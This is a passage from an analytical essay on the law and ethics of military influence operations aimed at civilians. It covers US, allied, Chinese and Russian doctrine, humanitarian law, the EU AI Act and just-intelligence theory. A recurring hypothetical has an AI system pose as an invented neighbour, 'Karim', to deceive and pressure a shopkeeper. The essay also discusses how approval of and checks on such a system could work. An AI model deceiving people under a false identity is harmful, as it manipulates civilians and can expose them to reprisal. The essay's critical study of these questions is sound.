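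The current rules are harder to examine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), a chart of military manuals, lists a newer volume on these operations, JP 3-53, which the public cannot read. The main policy instruction, the Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), is a controlled document. The Pentagon issued Joint Publication 3-04, the overall doctrine on information, in September 2022 but did not release it to the public, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD publishes revised doctrine on information*. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far down the chain of command the power to approve messages now goes.

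In December 2025, a memo brought back the name "psychological operations" without changing what the term covers. It also ordered a revision of the 2016 instruction, and the Department of War aimed to finish the whole change by the end of September 2026.

The 2014 procedure requires approval before production, which is impossible for replies that an AI system composes in conversation. Commanders could instead approve the system, its themes and its list of forbidden topics, much as they would brief a soldier before he talks to villagers. But a soldier holds one conversation at a time and can report back on it. Thousands of simultaneous conversations would need some other check, such as reading a sample or stopping the system when it goes beyond what they approved.

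Some in the field want faster approval. Small Wars Journal published an imagined scenario in which a truthful exposé of foreign influence waits more than 72 hours for legal review. Meanwhile, three million people watch a deepfake of an allied commander committing a war crime, and riots follow. This is a fair argument for releasing true, openly signed statements quickly, but it doesn't show that officers should approve a false neighbour like Karim as quickly, because the harm such a persona does is harder to foresee and correct.

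### Hidden sponsors and the American public

US law also requires a formal presidential finding before any agency carries out a covert action, under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* gives the legal definition of covert action as an activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government intends its role to be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. Secret propaganda is a standard example, and the Belfer Center's *Covert Action* lists it first among the forms of covert action. The requirement therefore depends on whether the government intends to hide its role, regardless of whether the message is true or its readers are civilians.

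The same statute, under its former number *50 USC 413b*, has a large exception for "traditional" military activities. In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress classed clandestine military operations in the information environment as traditional military activities. A military unit might therefore not need the presidential finding that the Central Intelligence Agency would need to post as Karim. The military is subject to other limits. The Joint Chiefs noted in 2014 that the policy then in force did not authorise covert psychological operations. But under the Army's 2023 manual, influence activities may be "attributable or nonattributable", subject to the necessary authority.

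The firmest distinction in American rules is between foreigners and the domestic public. The covert action statute forbids covert action intended to influence US political processes, public opinion, policies or media. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 to govern the intelligence services, sets the same limit. A president can rewrite the order alone, but only Congress can repeal the statute. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3093*, a copy of the code from the Congress that began in 2025, shows the statutory ban still in force.

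Other laws cover open communication. One bars the Pentagon from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" at home, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the law defines neither word. The better-known Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 kept the government's foreign broadcasts, such as Voice of America, away from American audiences for decades. Congress amended it in 2012 so that Americans could obtain this material, but the responsible agencies still may not spend their funds on influencing US public opinion. The amended rule applies only to the State Department and the government's civilian broadcasters. The act does not govern the military, although people often cite it as the law that stops the military from propagandising Americans. In March 2025 the president ordered the broadcasting agency to shrink to the legal minimum, which reduced its output but did not change these rules.

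The Federation of American Scientists (2010) noticed what it called a near contradiction in older Pentagon doctrine. Psychological operations forces were never to "target" US citizens anywhere, yet they could inform the domestic population during disasters. The 2014 doctrine resolves this by not classing the domestic work as a psychological operation. A civilian agency supplies and approves the messages, and soldiers deliver them. The two activities differ in more than name, because public safety warnings have a different purpose and a civilian in charge. But they use the same skills and equipment, and the safeguard depends on the agency wanting only to inform.

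The ban on covert action also depends on intention. Officers may not try to sway Americans, but the wording does not forbid a foreign operation whose posts Americans read and share. Online, an operation in a widely spoken language will almost certainly reach American readers, whatever its planners intend. The doctrine of double effect also distinguishes intended from unintended effects, but unlike the ban, it requires any unintended harm to be proportionate.

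The three messages fare differently depending on which part of the US government sends them:

| Message | Public affairs | Psychological operation | Covert action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected facts | No, because the account is unbalanced | Possible within an approved programme | Does not apply, because the army signs the message |
| Invented neighbour | No | Only with authority to hide the sponsor | Possible with a presidential finding |
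| Fear appeal | No, because it exaggerates the danger | Possible within an approved programme | Does not apply, because the army signs the message |

So an army whose public affairs rules forbid a message can still send it to the shopkeeper through another office. The Department of Defense's *Strategy for Operations in the Information Environment* (2023) seeks closer cooperation among psychological operations, public affairs, deception and other specialities. Coordination stops these offices from contradicting one another, but it also gives foreign audiences a reason to doubt public affairs, the only one that has promised to tell them the truth.

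### What success means

In the doctrine that JP 3-04 replaced, the Pentagon said information operations aimed to "influence, disrupt, corrupt, or usurp" adversaries' decision making. "Usurp" comes close to what philosophers mean by subverting someone's reasoning, and the old wording applied it only to adversaries and potential adversaries. The newer doctrine refers to affecting "drivers of behavior", which could include both good arguments and lack of sleep. The definition of psychological operations similarly lists emotions, motives and "objective reasoning" as things an operation might influence, without suggesting that an officer should prefer one to another.

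Commanders judge an operation's results by how people behave. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest tracking surrenders, defections, political participation and civilians' cooperation with requests. In Afghanistan, a US task force's detachment of social scientists, media analysts and cultural advisers followed opinion through surveys, focus groups and interviews. The doctrine has analysts use these methods to find out whether an operation is achieving its objectives, though the same methods could also show whether people had become more fearful or trusted their neighbours less.

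Judging proportionality requires weighing an operation's benefits against its harms to civilians. US doctrine counts some real benefits, including fewer civilian casualties when people know which areas to avoid. It also tells planners to anticipate unintended consequences, but mainly because these could damage the mission. Under this doctrine, an operation that got a shopkeeper to obey the army would count as a success even if he no longer trusted anyone on his street.

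### Allied practice

*Balancing act* (Jasper, Lokhorst and Rademaker, 2023) compares the Netherlands with Belgium, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The Royal Netherlands Army commissioned the study, which the researchers wrote for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank. They interviewed military practitioners from all five countries and then discussed invented cases with a group of soldiers, officials and academics.

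The five countries have no common definition of the activity. France places it under its cyber command, while the British army has a dedicated formation, the 77th Brigade. NATO doctrine focuses on behaviour, whereas the British army prefers to start with the audience because it sees behaviour as only an outward sign of what people think. This choice affects what counts as success. If only behaviour matters, terrifying a shopkeeper works as well as convincing him. An army that wants to understand its audience at least has to notice whether people are convinced or afraid, though it could use that understanding to frighten them more efficiently.

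The main legal obstacle the interviewees described was data protection. The European Union's privacy regulation exempts defence and foreign policy, but the Dutch law implementing it waives the exemption. Dutch forces therefore struggle to gather data on an audience before a mission, whereas the equivalent Belgian unit has more freedom. Privacy law limits persuasion by restricting data collection, which most doctrine ignores. If the army may not collect a shopkeeper's posts, it cannot use them to build a fear appeal, even though no rule mentions manipulation.

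One of the study's invented cases involves a brigade preparing to deploy to the Balkans. Parliament is due to vote on the mission in a month, and the brigade would deploy immediately afterwards. It plans to start influencing the population two weeks before deployment, and therefore before the vote. Although few of the participants would have suggested shelling the area before parliament had decided, they agreed that starting the influence campaign early was operationally desirable. They differed over whether their own countries' laws would allow it.

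Interviewees complained that influence attracts closer scrutiny than force does. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine makes a similar point by quoting the historian Philip Taylor, who asked whether it is really worse to persuade a man to drop his weapon than to shoot him. For an enemy soldier, persuasion is plainly not worse, but a civilian would otherwise be left alone. Jasper and colleagues attribute the extra scrutiny to doubts about control, since messages reach large groups and their effects can last for years. They suggest that soldiers should answer for the short-term effects and politicians for the long-term ones. That division would work only if politicians received a forecast of the long-term effects before they approved the operation.

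NATO's *AJP-10.1 Information Operations* (2023) lists separate NATO policies for psychological operations, public affairs and targeting among its related documents. NATO's definition of psychological operations refers to "approved audiences", so the approving authority decides who may be targeted. The alliance's work on cognitive warfare is broader. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters that develops new concepts, describes cognitive warfare as activities that influence, protect or disrupt the thinking of individuals, groups or whole populations to gain an advantage over an adversary. This description covers both protecting a population's thinking and disrupting it, which are morally very different. It also makes the population the object of these activities, even though the term "adversary" refers to someone else.

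Both Britain and Canada have had trouble confining such work to foreign populations. In January 2023 the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, promised an investigation into claims that the army had monitored UK citizens' social media posts. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Canadian military's operations command began an influence campaign aimed at Canadians without government approval. The chief of the defence staff stopped it. The command was so used to planning for foreign audiences that it applied the same methods at home. Soldiers trained to see every population as an "audience" may give little weight to a rule based on nationality.

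### China and Russia

China added the "three warfares" to the political work regulations of the People's Liberation Army in 2003. They are public opinion warfare, psychological warfare and legal warfare, which uses law to justify China's actions and constrain its opponents. The Pentagon's 2011 report to Congress on the Chinese military describes public opinion warfare as aimed at both domestic and international opinion. Chinese doctrine therefore lacks the boundary between domestic and foreign audiences, the one that matters most in American law, because the army serves the Communist Party, which regards guiding opinion at home as part of governing.

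Reflexive control is a theory that Russian military writers have discussed for decades, though it is not official Russian doctrine. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician and psychologist, developed it in the 1960s. The controller works out how an opponent reasons, then feeds him information that will lead him to reason his way, apparently of his own free will, to the decision the controller wants. The theory assumes that the opponent reasons well, so reflexive control does not bypass his reasoning. It is still a very clear case of manipulation on Renzo's account, because the controller uses the opponent's responsiveness to reasons against him.

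In Lefebvre's method, the opponent was typically a commander, as in the deception before Normandy. Using it on civilians would once have required modelling how each of them reasons, and no staff could do that for a whole town. An AI system that has read a shopkeeper's posts and can test arguments on him has at least a crude model of how he reasons.

In a 2011 paper on information activity, Russia's armed forces defined information war to include mass psychological work on a population to destabilise its society and state. As in the American manual, the harshest words describe what hostile powers do. Governments evidently recognise this kind of influence as an attack when it targets their own people, which makes it harder for them to call it harmless when they use it abroad.

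### Rules for AI

The most detailed official rules on AI and communication cover public affairs staff, who were already required to tell the truth. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires them to review and verify AI-generated material before release. They must tell the public when AI created content central to a product, and should consider doing so when it only edited the text. They must also label realistic AI images as illustrations. Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *Guiding Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, communication staff should be transparent about content they have enhanced with AI. A National Guard memo from July 2026 is similar in spirit. NGAUS's *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs* describes it as encouraging experiments while safeguarding accuracy and authenticity.

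The Department of Defense instruction applies only to public affairs. A press officer who uses AI to write an article about a new clinic has to say so, but the instruction does not cover a psychological operations team that uses AI to invent Karim. The Pentagon's general AI principles, adopted in 2020, do cover such a team, and they require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles would help investigators find out what a system had told the shopkeeper and help officers switch it off, but they do not address whether it should have been talking to him under a false name.

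Companies that sell AI models also set conditions. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it might let selected government agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence, but that its ban on disinformation campaigns would still apply to them. That ban covers Karim only if a true report from an invented man counts as disinformation. In its reports on accounts it has closed, OpenAI treats an influence operation as covert when the people behind it hide their identity or intentions. An operation using Karim counts as covert by that standard, whatever he says and whichever government invents him. The standard is close to Cibralic's view and stricter than US law.

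A company can enforce such a rule only while it can see how the customer uses the model, or at least cut off access. A military that runs an openly available model on its own computers needs nobody's permission. Even where a contract contains the rule, the shopkeeper cannot invoke it, because the parties are the company and the government.

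## What does the law say about propaganda aimed at civilians?

International humanitarian law consists of the treaties and customs that govern how the parties to an armed conflict fight. Much of it exists to protect civilians, but its rules on distinction (the legal term for discrimination) and proportionality mostly govern "attacks", and few lawyers think a message is an attack.

### Why a message is not an attack

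The main written version of both rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks directed at civilians, as well as attacks in which the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions, such as verifying their targets. The protocol covers wars between states, and the United States has never ratified it, but customary law contains versions of both rules that also apply to wars against insurgents.

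Under Article 49, an attack is any act of violence against the enemy, including a defensive one. Releasing poison gas counts because its effects are violent, even if the means are not. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a survey of national positions by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, finds wide agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or damage objects. Karim's message changes what the shopkeeper believes but does none of these things, so the officers who send it do not have to ask whether the shopkeeper is a legitimate target or whether the harm to him is excessive. They also need no special permission, because states may generally do whatever international law does not forbid (the Lotus principle).

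Article 48 refers to "operations" rather than attacks, but the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol takes the word to mean operations in which armed forces use violence, and expressly excludes ideological, political and religious campaigns. On that reading, the article does not cover propaganda, even though writing to civilians is surely an operation directed at them in the ordinary sense.

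In the Tallinn Manual, a group of legal experts applied existing law to cyber operations. The manual does not bind states, but lawyers rely on it heavily. The experts concluded that psychological operations are not attacks because they are not violent. Just Security's *Protecting the Information Space in Times of Armed Conflict* quotes the 2017 edition's view that leaflets and propaganda broadcasts "are not prohibited even if civilians are the intended audience".

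Most governments that have published a position agree that propaganda alone is not an attack, though they differ on what counts as one. Israel said in 2020 that an attack requires physical damage and that psychological warfare has therefore never been considered one. France and Germany accept that disabling a computer system can be an attack even without physical damage. On their view, switching off a town's network might be an attack, but persuading the whole town of something false would not be. Pakistan took a different position in 2023, classing the use of digital technology to spread "fear and chaos among the civilian population through disinformation" as a cyberattack that states should outlaw.

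The Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets out the US position. It was first published in 2015 and updated for the third time in July 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 Law of War Manual Revision* (2023). Cole's *Targeting TikTok* (2025) summarises the manual as treating propaganda as a legitimate tactic so long as it complies with the law of war, which Cole calls "a low bar". Under the manual, cyber operations that spread propaganda would generally not count as attacks, but such operations may not be directed at enemy civilians without military necessity. This test is looser than the philosophers' principle of necessity. The officers would need a military reason for inventing Karim, but they would not have to show that no less harmful method would work.

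### When a message leads to deaths

A false message can still kill people. Several states, including Denmark, Norway and the United States, count the foreseeable indirect effects of a cyber operation when deciding whether it is an attack. If hackers cut the power to a hospital and patients die, those deaths count. It is less clear whether deaths that follow from a false message count. Just Security gives the example of someone who drinks methanol and dies because a false report says it cures Covid-19. The report contributed to the death, but the victim also chose to act on it.

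Kaine Wofford, a student editor at the Georgetown Law Technology Review, describes a worse case in *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations*. Russia spread false information in Ukraine about evacuation times and routes and about where to find medical help, which Wofford says increased casualties. This is probably the strongest candidate for a message that counts as an attack, because people are harmed by doing what it tells them. The danger to the shopkeeper is less direct, because he would have to decide to defy the insurgents and they would have to decide to punish him. An army that knew how they treated defectors could still foresee both decisions.

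Even if the law treated a message as an attack, the legal rule of proportionality would not cover all of the message's harms. The rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. The Tallinn experts thought it reasonable to include mental suffering severe enough to amount to injury, but a few sleepless nights would hardly qualify. The rule does not cover the shopkeeper's false belief or his lost trust in his neighbours.

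Cole addresses the opposite problem of when an army may bomb a broadcaster or social media company that carries enemy propaganda. Lawyers usually say it may not, because propaganda contributes too indirectly to military operations, with a probable exception for media that incite atrocities, like the radio stations that incited genocide in Rwanda. Cole finds this exception incoherent, since incitement is a crime even if nobody acts on it and so may contribute nothing to a military operation. He would instead allow strikes on media that instigate military activity, a standard that requires a real effect. A serious objection is that his proposal would expose civilian platforms to bombing. It also assumes that propaganda can directly change what happens on the battlefield. A government that accepted this assumption to justify bombing an enemy's broadcaster would find it harder to argue that its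 own propaganda is too indirect to count as an attack.

### The rules that still apply

In *Foghorns of war*, Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha (2023) set out the limits on propaganda as legal advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets humanitarian law. They accept that a party to a war may try to influence civilians and even incite them to oppose the other side. They also concede that humanitarian law has no provision protecting the truth or democratic processes. But several rules apply to propaganda even when it is not an attack.

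One is the ban in Article 51(2) on acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, contains the same ban. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha write that hacking a network to send false air raid alarms could break this rule if the aim was to keep a city's inhabitants in terror or drive them out. The Tallinn experts thought a false tweet about a deadly disease spreading through the population, sent to cause panic, would not break it because the tweet was neither an attack nor a threat of one. The fear appeal is lawful for a similar reason, since it describes kidnappings by the insurgents. That reason would not apply if the army itself threatened to take the shopkeeper's son.

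Parties to a conflict also may not encourage others to break humanitarian law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had done so by giving the Contra rebels in Nicaragua a manual on psychological operations when unlawful acts were likely or foreseeable. Costa Rica repeats the rule in its official position on cyber operations and applies it to digital platforms. Direct and public incitement to genocide is a crime in its own right. So the army may urge villagers to stop paying the insurgents, but not to lynch the insurgents' collectors. This could be a practical problem for an AI system that composes its own replies, because a villager who wants revenge may ask it for encouragement.

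The ban on perfidy in Article 37 does not appear to cover Karim's deception of the shopkeeper. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to trust that the law protects him, or requires him to protect you, in order to betray that trust. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the article's examples, but the article prohibits only killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by such means. The shopkeeper is not an adversary, and nobody uses Karim to capture him. The rule might well apply if Karim invited an insurgent to a meeting where soldiers were waiting. Otherwise the article permits ruses of war, including misinformation. A separate rule forbids misuse of the red cross emblem, so Karim could not claim to work for the Red Cross.

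Article 57 imposes a wider duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. This provision is the most likely to cover ordinary propaganda because it is not limited to attacks, but its scope is uncertain. The Red Cross's commentary defines military operations as activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". Messages meant to clear a road before an offensive would fit that definition more easily than a year-long campaign to improve an army's reputation. It is also unclear whether sparing civilians means protecting them only from physical danger. Before encouraging civilians to speak up, officers who took the duty seriously would at least find out what the insurgents did to people who had done so.

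Medical and relief workers have stronger protection. *Protecting the global information space in times of armed conflict* (2021) quotes the Oxford Statement on information operations, which a group of international lawyers issued in June 2021. The statement includes the duties to respect and protect medical staff and facilities, and relief workers and their supplies. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha explain how a lie might violate these duties. If people come to believe an aid agency is working for the enemy, they may attack its staff, or the agency may have to stop distributing food. An army may still criticise an agency that has misused its funds. But if the system falsely told the shopkeeper that the local clinic was an insurgent front, the army might be breaking the law by obstructing relief work, even if he never harmed anyone.

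Propaganda can be unlawful even when it is accurate. The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from "insults and public curiosity", so an army may not use genuine footage of a captured insurgent's interrogation as propaganda if he has prisoner-of-war status. The Fourth Convention bars an occupying power from using propaganda, even if accurate, to get people in occupied territory to enlist in its forces. These rules are based on who might suffer and who holds power over whom, and accuracy does not affect either. Cibralic, by contrast, argued that accurate information is less worrying whatever the motive behind it.

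### War propaganda and freedom of thought

In the Lieber Institute's *Propaganda in Armed Conflict* (2026), the legal researcher Sally Longworth writes that international law does not prohibit propaganda as such, but that some kinds are unlawful because of their content. In human rights law, Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, which she takes to mean material intended to make people more willing to wage a war of aggression. Her examples include the false claims of genocide that Russia used to justify its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. This rule resembles Hurka's view of proportionality because it makes what a state may say depend partly on its cause. Article 20 also covers incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. The United States accepted the covenant on condition that Article 20 would not require it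 to restrict free speech.

The covenant also protects freedom of thought, which governments may not suspend even in an emergency, and the right to hold opinions without interference. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested that freedom of thought includes freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. This fits the shopkeeper's complaint much better than anything in the Geneva Conventions does. But the covenant contains no test for which alterations are impermissible, so a judge would have to choose, as the philosophers do, between hidden influence, trickery and indifference to reasons.

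The shopkeeper would also have to show that a foreign army owes him these rights. States disagree about whether their human rights duties extend to people abroad and how far they apply during a war. His case is harder to make when the army has no physical control over him or his town and reaches him only through his phone. Other lawyers appeal to his state's sovereignty or his people's right of self-determination, but those principles protect the community rather than him as an individual.

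### The Red Cross on cognitive warfare

In February 2026 the Red Cross policy adviser Pierrick Devidal wrote about cognitive warfare on the organisation's law and policy blog. He uses the term to cover operations that act on the brain physically as well as those that use messages. In his example, somebody disperses a crowd of civilians by spreading a false report of an imminent attack while using a sound cannon to cause panic. Much of the post concerns devices and drugs that can affect the brain, though Devidal acknowledges that real examples are hard to identify. Messages to a civilian such as a shopkeeper are among the milder operations that worry him.

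Devidal argues that existing law already covers cognitive warfare. It does not prohibit manipulating and deceiving the enemy as long as the method complies with humanitarian law. He rejects the argument that winning minds will make wars cleaner, pointing out that supporters of drones and cyber weapons made similar promises while cities were still being destroyed. He expects cognitive operations to add to the usual violence rather than replace it.

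Devidal is most concerned about secondary effects. People whom an army has taught to trust nobody will still distrust one another when the war ends, and the damage may spread across borders. He concludes that armed forces need to be able to understand and measure such effects to ensure that their operations are lawful. This goes further than the Tallinn Manual, which treats lost trust as irrelevant to whether a message is an attack. The duty of constant care could support his conclusion, but only if it covers non-physical harm. His argument is stronger when he appeals to human rights, including privacy, health and freedom of thought. He also suggests new laws on "neuro-rights" where they are needed.

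### A proportionality rule for information

Wofford proposes filling the gap with a new rule that would prohibit information operations directed at civilians that threaten their survival, if the operations are "excessive in relation to the anticipated concrete benefit for the war". The wording resembles Article 51, but the tests differ considerably.

| | Ordinary proportionality | Wofford's proposal |
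|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Attacks | All information operations directed towards civilians |
| Harm that counts | Incidental deaths, injuries and damage | Threats to civilians' survival |
| Benefit that counts | Concrete and direct military advantage | Concrete benefit for the war, including political and strategic gains |

The proposal covers more acts than the existing rule, but it also lets the army count more kinds of benefit. Reducing an enemy's international support would count as a benefit, though a purely speculative gain would not. Wofford adds that "excessive" does not require a strict balancing of harm against benefit.

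The proposal also changes which harm to civilians an army may weigh against the benefit. Ordinary proportionality covers only incidental harm, because Article 51 forbids deliberately attacking civilians, whatever the benefit. Wofford's rule applies to messages aimed at civilians, and a large enough benefit could justify threatening their survival. He does not seem to want this result, since he also writes that the rule would prohibit disinformation that prevents civilians from making informed decisions about their survival. A flat ban on such disinformation would express that aim better, and the balancing test could still apply to less dangerous messages.

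The rule as Wofford wrote it does not cover those less dangerous messages, because it does not extend to inconvenience, irritation or stress. It would cover Karim's message only if the risk of reprisal threatened the shopkeeper's life, and it probably would not cover the fear appeal at all.

Just Security's contributors want to protect the broader "information space" in which citizens exchange information and make collective decisions. They imagine a state at war secretly altering the websites of enemy newspapers and broadcasters and rewriting the studies of enemy research institutes, until the public no longer knows what to believe. This could do lasting damage even if nobody died. They suggest that lawyers could reinterpret humanitarian law to cover such harm, or that states could write separate rules, perhaps for peacetime as well as war. They expect neither to happen soon, since states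 have shown little interest in treating the consequences of information warfare as a humanitarian matter.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect, so operators can breach the ban without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The article also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

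A lender in Europe that used AI-generated neighbours to push struggling shopkeepers into ruinous loans would probably be breaking the EU's AI Act, and could be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. An army could use the same techniques without breaking the Act, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. That may be reasonable for weapons, which humanitarian law regulates in detail, but international law mostly permits the manipulation of civilians.

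The exclusion depends on what the system is used for. A company that sells one model to both advertisers and an army has to make it comply with the Act, although the army's use remains exempt. If the army later lent its persuasion system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use.

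## Do norms made for war and spying apply to persuasion?

International law permits most propaganda aimed at civilians, so any stricter limits would have to come from ethics. Discrimination, necessity and proportionality are the obvious candidates, but philosophers developed them for killing and later adapted them for spying. An army that writes to a shopkeeper while posing as someone called Karim is doing neither. Some philosophers would adapt the principles again for persuasion, while others think that describing persuasion in terms of war distorts the subject.

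### The case for borrowing

Michael Quinlan, a senior British defence official, wrote in 2007 that intelligence work unavoidably involves acts "seriously contrary to the moral rules accepted as governing most human activity". That year David Omand, who had held senior posts in British intelligence, argued that states cannot properly understand some important threats without secret intelligence. Bellaby starts from both points. War poses a similar problem, since killing is normally wrong but a state may have to do it to protect people. Thinkers in the just war tradition have had centuries to work out when killing is justified, and Quinlan, Omand, Bellaby and Angela Gendron all took that tradition as a model for intelligence.

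The obvious objection is that intelligence is not war. Much of it looks more like police work, and comparing it to war might make it too permissive, because wartime emergencies lower the threshold for acting. Bellaby replies that it is not police work either, since it deals with threats to whole communities. He borrows the structure of just war theory, in which there is a general presumption against harming people and anyone who wants to override it has to answer a fixed set of questions. Omand's version of one such question is whether the likely impact of an operation is in proportion to the harm it is meant to prevent, and an officer could ask the same question about Karim.

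To extend the theory from killing to spying, Bellaby needs an account of harm that goes beyond injury. He bases it on "vital interests", which people need in order to pursue any version of a good life. They include physical and mental integrity, autonomy, liberty, self-worth and privacy. A surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another, so a government cannot excuse taking away people's privacy by pointing out how safe they are. Harm to each interest also varies in degree, so Bellaby can rank methods on his ladder of escalation.

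Because autonomy is on the list, deceiving the shopkeeper can count as a harm even if the insurgents never find out what he did. This is a good reason to think the theory could cover persuasion. On the ladder, a modest threat would be enough to justify a slightly one-sided leaflet, but it would take a serious threat to justify months of conversation with an invented friend.

### Learning secrets and planting beliefs

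But the ladder is designed for collecting information, where each step supplies evidence for or against the next. In persuasion, a mildly misleading message may show the army what works on the shopkeeper, but not whether he has done anything that would justify deceiving him further. An intelligence service that has spied on an innocent man can also stop and destroy his file, whereas an army cannot easily undo a belief it has instilled.

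In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2021) doubts that the theory suits even the collection of secrets. He compares it with just war theory principle by principle, and his clearest example of a mismatch is last resort. A state should go to war only when other means have failed, but it should gather intelligence first, because it cannot choose sensibly between diplomacy, sanctions and war until it knows what threat it faces. Bellaby keeps a principle of last resort but takes it to mean that a service should try less harmful methods before more harmful ones, which is close to what other writers call necessity.

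Miller finds other mismatches between war and spying. The main legitimate purpose of war is defence against aggression, and wars end. Spying serves national security, a much vaguer purpose with no end point, so an intelligence service can easily reuse for one purpose what it gathered for another. Intelligence also seldom removes a threat by itself. Soldiers or police use it to decide what to do about the threat.

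Miller's last objection is that people cannot know what a discovery will be worth before they make it. Suppose an intelligence unit persuades a disaffected member of a terrorist group to find out whether the group can build a radioactive "dirty bomb". He learns that it cannot and has no plans to, but the group becomes suspicious and murders him. His death was unnecessary, though the unit could not have known that beforehand. Miller thinks this is a problem for Bellaby's ladder, because a service can estimate how much harm a method does but not what the service will gain from it. The objection seems too strong. Proportionality concerns expected goods and harms, and the unit could at least estimate the chance that there was a bomb. That estimate might be very poor, but so are many of the estimates that planners use in war.

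Miller confines this argument to collecting, analysing and sharing intelligence. Persuasion differs from those activities on almost every point he raises, and the differences bring it closer to war. An army that writes to the shopkeeper already knows what it wants him to do and can say beforehand how valuable that would be. If he stops supplying the insurgents, the message itself has reduced the threat. The army also doesn't have to deceive him to find out whether it should, so it can't justify deception as a first resort. The objection about last resort therefore counts against just intelligence theory as an account of spying, but not against requiring an army to try honest persuasion before it invents Karim.

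Spying does sometimes involve planting beliefs. Miller thinks an officer might be justified in deceiving a terrorist's innocent relative to get information, although killing her would certainly be wrong. His reason is that life has more moral weight than privacy. But the officer doesn't need the relative's false belief to last after she has talked, while the shopkeeper's is meant to last and to guide a decision that could get him killed.

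### Covert action and the defence of rights

States have long used their intelligence services to change events as well as to learn about them. In 1948 the American diplomat George Kennan recommended "political warfare", meaning the use of "all the means at a nation's command, short of war". The philosopher Andrew Alexandra examines such activities in two chapters of Henschke, Miller and colleagues' *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions* (2024), and holds that discrimination, necessity and proportionality apply to political warfare as they do to ordinary warfare.

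One of Alexandra's examples is a report that the CIA diluted pesticides that hostile countries were buying on the international market, presumably to weaken their governments by causing food shortages and unrest. Alexandra calls the farmers and the people they feed the proximate targets and the regime the distal target. He considers the operation illegitimate because the proximate targets had done nothing to lose their protection from intentional harm. The example is relevant to persuasion because it shows that an operation can violate discrimination without violence. An army that deceives shopkeepers to weaken insurgents has the same kind of plan, although a shopkeeper who supplies the insurgents is more involved than a farmer who merely lives under a bad government.

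Alexandra also rejects a common excuse for covert action, that the other side did it first. International law allows a state to answer a wrongful act with countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, provided they are proportionate, aim to end the wrong, and stop when it stops. A state that hides its role cannot meet these conditions, because the offender does not know why it is suffering or how to make it stop. Secret propaganda could still be defensible on other grounds, such as avoiding a war, but not as a countermeasure.

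Alexandra's chapter on psychological operations, however, treats them as speech. He argues that people have a right to speak and to hear, so in peacetime the burden of proof falls on those who want to stop a message. He approves of the broadcasts that Józef Światło, a defector from the Polish secret police, began making to Poland in 1954 on a station supported by the US government. Światło described torture and rigged elections, and listeners knew who he was. Alexandra thinks they had a right to hear him even though the Polish government did not want them to.

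One chapter therefore treats covert action as interference in another country, which needs a justification, while the other treats a psychological operation as speech, which is permissible until someone shows otherwise. Karim fits both descriptions. Alexandra grounds free speech in the shared pursuit of truth, which suggests a way to decide between them. The army can claim the protection due to speech when it signs its messages, as it does with the selected facts. Its claim is much weaker when it invents a neighbour, because listeners trying to work out what is true need to know who is speaking.

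In *Reply to Critics*, Cécile Fabre (2023) sets a stricter condition on the purpose of an operation. She argues that espionage is justified only as a means of protecting people's fundamental moral rights to the freedoms and resources they need for a flourishing life. On this view, a country resisting an unjust invasion may steal secrets from the companies that arm the invader, but not merely to help its own companies compete. If the same condition governs persuasion, it could allow a campaign to protect villagers from insurgents who shoot schoolteachers, but it would rule out a campaign to win a mining contract, even one that told only small lies. Like Hurka's view of war, this condition rules out some operations before anyone weighs the harms.

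Fabre does not think psychological warfare is wrong in itself; if it were, much wartime propaganda would be ruled out. But she criticises Ukraine for identifying dead Russian soldiers by facial recognition and posting images of them so that their families would learn of the deaths. The Red Cross could have told the families without putting the pictures online. This objection applies the principle of necessity to a message, and it does not depend on whether the message is true.

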